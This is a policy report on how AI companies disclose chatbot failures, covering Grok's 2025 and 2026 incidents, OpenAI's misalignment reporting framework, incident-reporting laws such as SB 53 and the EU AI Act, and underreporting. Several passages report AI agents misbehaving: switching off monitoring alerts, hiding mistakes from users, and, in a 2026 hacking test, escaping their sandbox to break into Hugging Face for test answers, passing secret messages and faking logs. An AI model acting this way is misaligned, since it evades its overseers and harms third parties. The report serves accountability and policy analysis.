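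In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior" and said it began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A software update had brought old instructions back into use, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt.

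xAI also explained how it had found the cause. Staff ran experiments that included taking out parts of the instructions, and identified three passages as responsible. Willison (2025) quotes them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok had therefore repeated the hatred in some threads instead of refusing to join in.

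This statement scores 10, more than OpenAI's full account of the flattery, but its explanation is less certain than the score suggests. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that on 12 July Elon Musk, who owns xAI, complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", while xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the model. Both explanations could be true if the instructions triggered something the model had already learned. An outsider could test this by giving the same three passages to other companies' models. If those models answered a hateful thread without praising Hitler, xAI's instructions would be only part of the explanation.

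### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI's promise to publish its prompts failed within two months. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the passages xAI blamed in July appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Because the update had revived old instructions, staff may not have thought of it as a prompt change. Either way, the public had no chance to comment on the passage before Grok used it.

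The other two promises are harder to judge from outside. A software update introduced the July fault, so a rule about editing prompts might not have covered it. xAI reported noticing the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, several hours after they began, and the bot kept running until about 3 pm. If the round-the-clock team existed by then, it didn't act quickly enough.

xAI did better for a while afterwards. When Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname, found a joke and called itself "MechaHitler", xAI changed the prompt and put the details on GitHub, as Willison (2025) records. By November, the repository held prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and several other uses. But SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, showed in May 2026 that xAI had not updated the repository for six months. Grok's prompts may have stayed the same all that time,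 but it is more likely that xAI had stopped publishing the changes.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

Early in 2026, people used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs, and the results caused an outcry in several countries. On 14 January, X's safety team announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The team said X would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The announcement came hours after California's attorney general opened an investigation, according to Gulf News' *X announces measures to prevent Grok from undressing images* (2026).

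X announced new limits more than it explained a failure, and the limits did not hold at first. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned multiple reports that users could still undress people in existing images. *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) reported that the feature also remained available in other apps. X's promise about editing referred to "the Grok account", so a careful reader might have suspected that it did not cover those apps.

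Outsiders could test this promise in minutes by asking for a forbidden image (of a consenting adult, preferably themselves), but nobody outside xAI can test a promise to review prompts more carefully. A company that wants people to believe its remedy should describe it in a way that lets them test it.

### Reasons to disclose and reasons to hold back

Users need a warning when they may still be acting on a bad answer. A traveller given the wrong train time needs it before leaving for the station, and someone who stopped taking medication because of a chatbot's answer needs it even more urgently. A notice inside the affected conversations would be much more likely to reach them than a blog post, and the company can send it before knowing the cause.

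Other developers also benefit, because any company that trains on thumbs ratings could repeat OpenAI's mistake and can now look for it. The effect on trust is less certain. Willison was delighted by OpenAI's full account, but he is an expert who enjoys technical detail. VentureBeat found users who remained sceptical of the proposed fixes.

Companies have four main reasons to say less.

Privacy is a good reason for a company to withhold conversations, but a weak one for withholding the dates, causes and totals of a failure. The case for withholding those details is stronger if the failure affected only a handful of people, since friends might recognise one of them from a description.

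Companies have reason to worry that disclosing a failure will expose them to liability. OpenAI volunteered that it had no launch tests for flattery, and Georgetown Law's brief, written partly for enforcers, reports that OpenAI "admits" this. A claimant's lawyer could also present the disclosure as an admission. But lawyers can often obtain internal documents during a lawsuit, so silence may only delay the admission while more users are harmed. Fear of liability probably explains much of companies' silence, but the public has little reason to accept it as an excuse.

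The risk of misuse is a reason to delay publishing details of failures that someone can exploit. A precise description of how users got round Grok's image restrictions, for example, would help others do the same. The usual practice in software security is to report a flaw to whoever can fix it before publishing it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies this approach to flaws the company finds in other companies' products. Failures such as flattery or an invented timetable give attackers little to exploit, so there is little reason to delay disclosing them.

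An early diagnosis can be wrong, so companies have reason to be careful when naming a cause. On 9 July, Musk blamed Grok's behaviour on its being "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, xAI blamed its own instructions. A company can avoid a premature diagnosis by publishing the symptoms and dates at once and labelling the cause as unknown. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had switched off internal monitoring alerts, and wrote that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

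For a chatbot that the public is using, these reasons mostly support publishing a short warning as soon as the company confirms the failure and a full account later. OpenAI roughly did this in 2025, although its short statement came after most of the danger from the update had passed.

### Who spoke first

Critics accuse companies of disclosing mainly what users have already exposed. The failures in the table, which come from this report's earlier cases and a few newer ones, are a test of this claim.

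| Failure | Who made it public first | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's threat to Vidhay Reddy, 2024 | The user | A short statement without a cause |
| Cursor's invented login policy, 2025 | A customer | A founder's apology and correction |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Users | Two statements |
| Grok's replies, May and July 2025 | Anyone reading X | A statement each time |
| Claude's three faults, 2025 | Users | A post-mortem |
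| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Users of X | New restrictions |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Users | A post-mortem |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2026 | Users noticed an odd instruction in Codex | A report on the cause |
| ChatGPT naming the wrong earthquake | OpenAI, from stored conversations | A research article |
| Misbehaviour in tests of Claude | Anthropic | System cards |
| Agents switching off alerts, 2026 | OpenAI | A blog post |

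The charge is well supported for failures that many users could see. Timing alone doesn't prove that publicity forced the companies to speak, and OpenAI says its own monitoring had helped reveal the flattery by Sunday. But OpenAI had not planned to announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the flattery, and he found it notable that OpenAI had published anything.

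Companies do reveal some failures that nobody else has noticed. OpenAI published examples that its models had found in users' real conversations, even though some were embarrassing. But these disclosures tend to concern tests, internal work or individual chats, and they rarely include the number of customers affected. They also attract less attention than a viral screenshot, so companies may look more secretive than they are.

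A larger bias runs in the other direction, because a case can't appear in any such table if the company finds the failure and says nothing and no outsider notices. In September 2026, OpenAI faced criticism for acknowledging some unauthorised activity by its agents only after outsiders had reported it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

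### Which promises bind a company

After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, to explain their known limitations, and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Users can compare the announcements with changes they notice, but they won't know whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch for this reason unless it tells them.

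OpenAI went further on 16 September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which is broad enough to include the flattery of 2025. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify someone outside the company.

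OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In some cases, models hid mistakes from users or uploaded files to the internet to cite them. One case dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so the public heard of it about 11 months later. Under the new targets, a simple case should take days, but an employee first has to recognise the failure as misalignment and flag it. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how common such behaviour is.

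None of these promises gives users a right to be told what went wrong. OpenAI calls its framework voluntary, and both OpenAI and xAI can change their policies without asking anyone. OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but those reports go to authorities (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

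A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. In the United States, for example, consumer protection agencies can act against companies that mislead customers about their practices. This might apply to a company that falsely claims to publish every prompt change. An agency would have to take up the case and show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

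Business customers can get firmer commitments by contract. VentureBeat reports that analysts advise them to ask for audits, tests of the model's behaviour and control over system prompts. The railway could add a clause requiring its developer to give notice before changing the model and to report known faults within a fixed number of days. Passengers would still depend on the railway to pass on any warnings.

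## Reporting failures to authorities

A few laws require companies to report certain AI failures to a government office, whether or not they tell the public. As of December 2026, these laws cover only a small share of chatbot failures, because lawmakers wrote them mainly to address disasters, suicides and leaked personal data. For example, none of them would require a company to report that its assistant had sent 400 travellers to a train that doesn't exist.

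| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report |
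| SB 243, California | Operators of companion chatbots | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | The figures, on the office's website |
| AI Act, Article 55, EU | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 73, EU, postponed to December 2027 or later | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days | Nothing |
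| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Organisations that control personal data | National data protection authority | 72 hours | A notice to the people affected, if the risk to them is high |
| Data-breach law, California | Businesses that hold certain personal data | The people affected, and the Attorney General if there are more than 500 | 30 days, then 15 more for the Attorney General | The notice, on the Attorney General's website |

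### What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or have started to. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers set by training) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
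2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

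The law doesn't define "loss of control". This matters for chatbots because the third kind is the most likely to cover the death of a single user. A lawyer could argue that a model is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's rules, but that argument seems weak because the developer can still change or withdraw the model at any time.

The report can be very short, but it must give the date of the incident, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers and members of the public can both file confidentially through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

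The reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue over a missed report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

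The law also protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). They can report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. A support agent who reads a message like Allan Brooks's probably isn't in this group, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect them.

### The break-in that California did not count

The first prominent test of SB 53 involved agents rather than a public chatbot. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a late discovery also delays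 the deadline.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the break-in against the four definitions. The first three require kinds of actual harm that did not occur. Under the fourth, it was unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

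At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings considerably strengthen the case for deception, but they are weaker evidence of a risk of mass deaths or billion-dollar damage.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the law has the order wrong, because officials need details to judge whether an incident shows a greater risk, but the developer has to report those details only if it does. They would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected or reveal a safety failure. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit would be reasonable if reporting were burdensome, but a report of a few sentences takes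 very little work.

OpenAI has also asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the proposal would require companies to monitor models under training or evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security and compromise that company's confidential data. This would probably cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but not another update that makes a chatbot flatter its users.

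In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Only the legislature can change SB 53's four definitions, so an order from the governor cannot.

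### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena, so a chatbot failure too mild to qualify in one state is too mild in all three. New York differs mainly in its deadline, which gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. New York also allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

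A developer that operates in both states has to plan for New York's 72-hour deadline. This leaves little time to find a cause, so the developer will often have to state in its first report that the cause is unknown.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It excludes some bots, such as those used only for customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably qualifies because many people use it for company, but a developer could dispute this.

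No single event triggers a report under SB 243. From 1 July 2027, each operator must file a yearly report that gives:

- the number of times its chatbot referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts;
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users.

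The count measures only how often a safeguard operated. A yearly report might include the referrals that OpenAI cites in the Raine case, but it would not include what ChatGPT wrote between them. An operator's count could rise because more users are in distress, because its detector has become more sensitive, or because it has more users.

SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue without waiting for the state to act. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

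In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires operators to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents if their child has threatened self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It also requires independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Warning a parent could prevent a death, which a yearly count cannot do, but it may also reveal something the child wanted to keep private.

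### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a much broader trigger. Article 3 of its AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
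- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

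The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It has 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

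The Code also commits signatories to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A developer that ignores published logs would have trouble showing that it had met this commitment. The American state laws contain no similar instruction to search.

Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants, mark exams or assess creditworthiness. Their providers must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. They normally have at most 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such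 as medical devices.

An assistant for the general public is not high-risk under the EU AI Act merely because people ask it serious questions. But a company that uses the same model to reject job applicants could have to file reports under Article 73 from December 2027, while the model's developer has to file them under Article 55.

### When exposed chats count as a data breach

Data-breach laws concern how a company protects information, whether or not AI produced it. Under the GDPR, a *personal data breach* is a breach of security that leads to personal data being accidentally or unlawfully destroyed, lost or altered, or being disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The organisation must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must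 also tell the people affected.

The railway would normally have this duty for its assistant, because it decides why and how to use its passengers' data. If the model's developer leaks the chats while processing them for the railway, the developer has to tell the railway without undue delay.

California's law is narrower, applying only to unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. The data must also be of a type the law lists, such as a name together with a social security number or medical information, or an email address together with its password. The law may therefore not cover a chat about a love affair, even if its exposure would be deeply embarrassing.

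### Five failures under these laws

The next table assumes each failure happens again in early 2027, to users in California, New York and the EU. "Uncertain" means a reasonable lawyer could argue either way.

| Failure | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 243 | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | Data-breach law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | No | No | Uncertain | No | No |
| Weeks of degraded answers | No | No | No | No | No |
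| Suicide after long conversations | Probably not | Only as part of the yearly count | Probably yes | No | No |
| Exposed share links | No | No | Probably not | No | Uncertain |
| Invented company policy | No | No | No | No | No |

The updated ChatGPT's flattery is not itself one of the harms on the EU's list. But if a user stopped taking medication because ChatGPT praised the decision, and then became seriously ill, the developer might have to report it. The developer would first have to learn of the illness and then accept that the update indirectly led to it. A screenshot of the praise would not show that the user became ill or that the update contributed to the illness.

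Faults that degrade a chatbot's answers, like those in Claude in 2025, can waste the time of a very large number of people, but under the AI laws many small harms do not add up to a severe one. A thousand programmers each losing a day's work would not count as a serious incident. If the bad answers caused someone to destroy valuable property, the EU column could change to "uncertain".

The words "directly or indirectly" make the EU's definition wide enough to cover a suicide that a chatbot contributed to. A developer may still deny that its chatbot contributed, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. It may also learn of the death only when the family sues, months later. Article 55 does not specify whether deaths outside the EU count, which matters because most of the known cases come from North America. California and New York would probably not require a report of an individual death, for the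 reasons given above about "loss of control".

Some ChatGPT users who created share links had ticked a box that let search engines list their chats. OpenAI could argue that this was not a breach, because its security worked and the users authorised the disclosure. A regulator could reply that people didn't understand the box. The argument for a breach is stronger in Grok's case, because xAI gave its users no warning. Exposure without a security breach might still violate other GDPR rules, but those don't set a 72-hour deadline. Article 55 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply, because the fault lay in the web page and not in the model.

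Cursor's customers lost some time and perhaps a subscription because of the invented policy. A consumer protection agency could investigate a similar case, but the company would not have to report it. SB 243 would not apply, because it excludes bots used only for customer service.

### No public filings so far

As of December 2026, no reports or penalties under SB 53 were publicly known. The reports are confidential, so Cal OES may have received some. According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She also said that no company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, so a lack of reports would not prove that companies had broken the law.

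The first official summary of incidents is due in 2027. If it lists none, readers won't be able to tell whether none happened, companies didn't report them, or the definitions excluded them. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which may reveal more than the summary.

No incident report or fine under Article 55 is publicly known either. New York's reporting duty has not yet taken effect, and the first figures under SB 243 are more than six months away. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

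### Telling the police about a user

A company may also have to decide whether to report a person. This decision is separate from reporting a failure, because a user can reveal plans for violence to a chatbot that answers as its developer intended.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that staff considered telling the police but decided against it. OpenAI contacted Canada's federal police, the RCMP, after the attack, as the force confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police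 were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the account, and some wanted to call the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm campaigning against OpenAI, so its claims warrant some caution. The firm quotes OpenAI's threshold for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

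O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had found the account, and human reviewers had checked both whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The letter then describes several changes:

- OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed a target, a means and a time before it refers a case.
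- Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.
- Canadian police will get a direct point of contact.
- OpenAI will improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. The ban had therefore not stopped the attacker from using ChatGPT or helped OpenAI monitor that use.

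The letter, dated 26 February, about two weeks after the attack, says that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with experts "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in use before the attack, OpenAI could have used them to review accounts it had recently banned. The letter doesn't mention such a review. Any company that lowers its threshold should do one, starting with the cases its staff disagreed about.

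No one can yet say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The public hasn't seen the conversations, and the police might have visited and found no grounds to act.

American law generally lets a provider disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a user's plan to shoot people is not one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is uncertain whether a private chat with an assistant makes its provider a hosting service.

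### Privacy and false alarms

People may describe violent thoughts to a chatbot because they are writing a novel, remembering an assault or trying to calm down after an argument. If they expect the police to read what they write, some will stop asking for help. In a statement that Edelson cites, OpenAI argued that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. An armed visit can do more serious harm to someone in a mental health crisis.

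The large number of users makes it harder to decide whom to report, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. A classifier flags 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users, which is 8,000 people. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms but also a third of the real cases. The police receive 140 names, 60 of people who are planning an attack and 80 of people who are not, and the other 40 attackers go unreported.

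A lower threshold would catch some of those 40 and send the police to more innocent people. OpenAI's new criteria involve this trade-off, because a user who names no target, means or time is harder to distinguish from one who is only angry. After Tumbler Ridge, the case for accepting more false alarms is strong, since a careful welfare check does less harm than a mass shooting. But that case depends on the police being careful. OpenAI can't control how they carry out the checks, though it can influence them by telling them how uncertain it is.

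Outsiders could judge the new policy if OpenAI published how many users it refers to the police and how many of those referrals the police consider credible. In the letter, O'Leary promises work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but gives no figures. If OpenAI also published how many referrals its staff considered and rejected, outsiders could see how often it faces a decision like the one in June 2025.

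### Public registers of incidents

Voluntary registers accept many failures that the laws leave out. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| | Legal reporting | Voluntary registers |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Mainly the company | Journalists and anyone who submits a report |
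| What qualifies | A harm or event that the law defines | Almost any AI incident, and hazards that might cause one |
| Can it compel an answer? | Yes, within the law's limits | No |
| Who can read it | Mostly officials | Everyone |

According to Longpre and colleagues, the OECD doesn't accept anonymous reports, unlike the AI Incident Database. The OECD's form has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The organisations that run the two registers can't require a company to hand over the stored conversation, so an entry is only as reliable as the article or log it is based on. The news media also cover some failures far more than others, which skews both registers.

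The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event into one entry, and an AI system writes the summary and labels. The entry on the London study of scheming shows the limits of this method. The study covered nearly 700 cases but has a single entry, so counting entries would badly understate the number of events. The software labelled 14 of the 15 articles about the study as describing an incident. It labelled the other as describing only a hazard because it found no direct harm in that article. The OECD warns on the page that the contents should not be treated as its official view.

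Even so, a register is often the only place to publicly record a failure that no law covers. Cursor's invented policy has an entry in the AI Incident Database, but no law in the table would have required a report of it. A user with a log of a similar failure can send it to the company and to a register, with a share link and the date. Signatories of the EU's Code have agreed to check incident databases, so the entry may reach a developer whose support desk ignored the original complaint.

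## Estimating the failures nobody reports

An incident register can list a failure only if someone noticed it, blamed the chatbot, kept a record and told somebody. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to a funnel, because some failures drop out at every step. The few that remain tend to be easier to notice and prove, and more interesting to read about, than the rest.

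### Users who don't notice, don't mind or can't report

Many users never notice a failure. F-Secure (2026) surveyed 1,500 chatbot users in the US and UK, and 35.5% said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. F-Secure sells security software, so it has some interest in alarming results, but the figure is plausible. Other users notice a failure only after acting on the answer. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American users of language models, and 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a model's information, a figure that excludes people who never discovered their mistake.

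Some users notice what the chatbot is doing and like it. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, the worrying conversations earned more thumbs-up than average.

Some users are ashamed to report failures. People who use a chatbot at work or in their studies without permission may hide it, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns that such cases may be common but rarely reported. In the Elon survey, 35% of users had felt they were cheating. This suggests a motive for silence, but it doesn't show how many failures go unreported.

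Users in a crisis may be unable to report anything. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm to mental health that people sent to the Human Line Project. The affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Loss of insight, in which people can't recognise that they are ill, appeared in 60% of the second-hand accounts but only 22% of the first-hand ones. All four accounts of suicide necessarily came from someone else. The second-hand accounts may describe more severe cases, and the researchers couldn't verify any of the accounts. Still, a company that relies only on reports from its account holders will probably hear least from those in the worst condition.

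Children's own accounts are also largely missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found no child's own account, because every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. But 12 of the 95 first-hand accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from people who gave an age under 18, so some young people do report when invited to through a form.

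### How often users complain

Even users who notice a bad answer seldom tell the company. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 programmers who used a chat assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model judged about 7% of turns, roughly 2,500, to be negative in tone. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on a different one of these negative turns, 92% of the negative turns would have had no rating.

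A programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer or happy with a wrong one, so tone does not prove whether the assistant failed. Some dissatisfied users probably just stopped using the assistant. Users who sounded unhappier in the first few weeks were slightly less likely to use it in the following weeks (a correlation of 0.15).

Ordinary ChatGPT users also give little feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million conversations in which only 3.89% contained any feedback, even counting remarks such as "wrong" typed into the chat.

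Some people don't know they can complain. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024). Of the 78 who had never given feedback in the product, 34.6% didn't know they could. About 80% of all respondents had not shared feedback anywhere else, such as on social media. The researchers sought people who gave feedback, so the survey can't show how common feedback is.

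Users who do complain get little encouragement to do it again. Of the 152 respondents who had sent OpenAI written comments, only 11.2% had received any follow-up. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes a few users of companion chatbots who said companies had met their reports of harm with deflection, blame or silence.

None of these studies started from a set of known failures and counted how many of them users reported. Without such a count, nobody can state a true reporting rate.

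### Failures that leave no record within reach

A user who regrets a conversation may delete it, and the company usually deletes its own copy within about 30 days. If a relative or lawyer asks about the conversation more than two months later, the user's own screenshots may be the only record left.

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy of the conversations, so it can't search them later, replay them with a new model or include them in a random sample. Customers who ask for this arrangement often handle confidential material, so a wrong answer may matter more than in an ordinary chat. The deployer can keep its own copy and review it. The provider could also run a classifier while the model answers and save only the daily totals of flagged answers, which would show a sudden rise but not what the assistant wrote.

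The developer of a self-hosted model knows even less, because it receives neither the conversations nor a count of them. Anyone can download open-weight models, including many of Alibaba's Qwen models, and run them on their own machines. Download figures don't help much, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. People can also alter the model, so the developer may not be responsible for a failure. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one. For these models, published logs and reports from deployers are almost the only evidence of failures in use.

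A company may also store a conversation that its software can't assess. A mania classifier that staff tested only in English may miss a manic user who writes in Tagalog, and no one will have built a classifier for a failure that nobody has defined. Outsiders usually can't tell which languages a company's classifiers handle well. The company can find out by having native speakers label a test set in each language and comparing the classifier's recall across languages.

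Finally, staff may find a failure and tell nobody outside. OpenAI took about 11 months to disclose one case from October 2025, and outsiders can't count the cases that a company never discloses. Listed companies must describe their main risks in filings for American investors, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares these filings with known incidents. But the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

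### An invented example with 10,000 failures

The numbers in this table are invented. Out of 10,000 failures, users notice 30%. Of the failures they notice, they report 5% to the company and publish 1%. In the last column, users have become twice as likely to publish.

| | Before | After the habit of posting doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Noticed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reported to the company | 150 | 150 |
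| Published | 30 | 60 |

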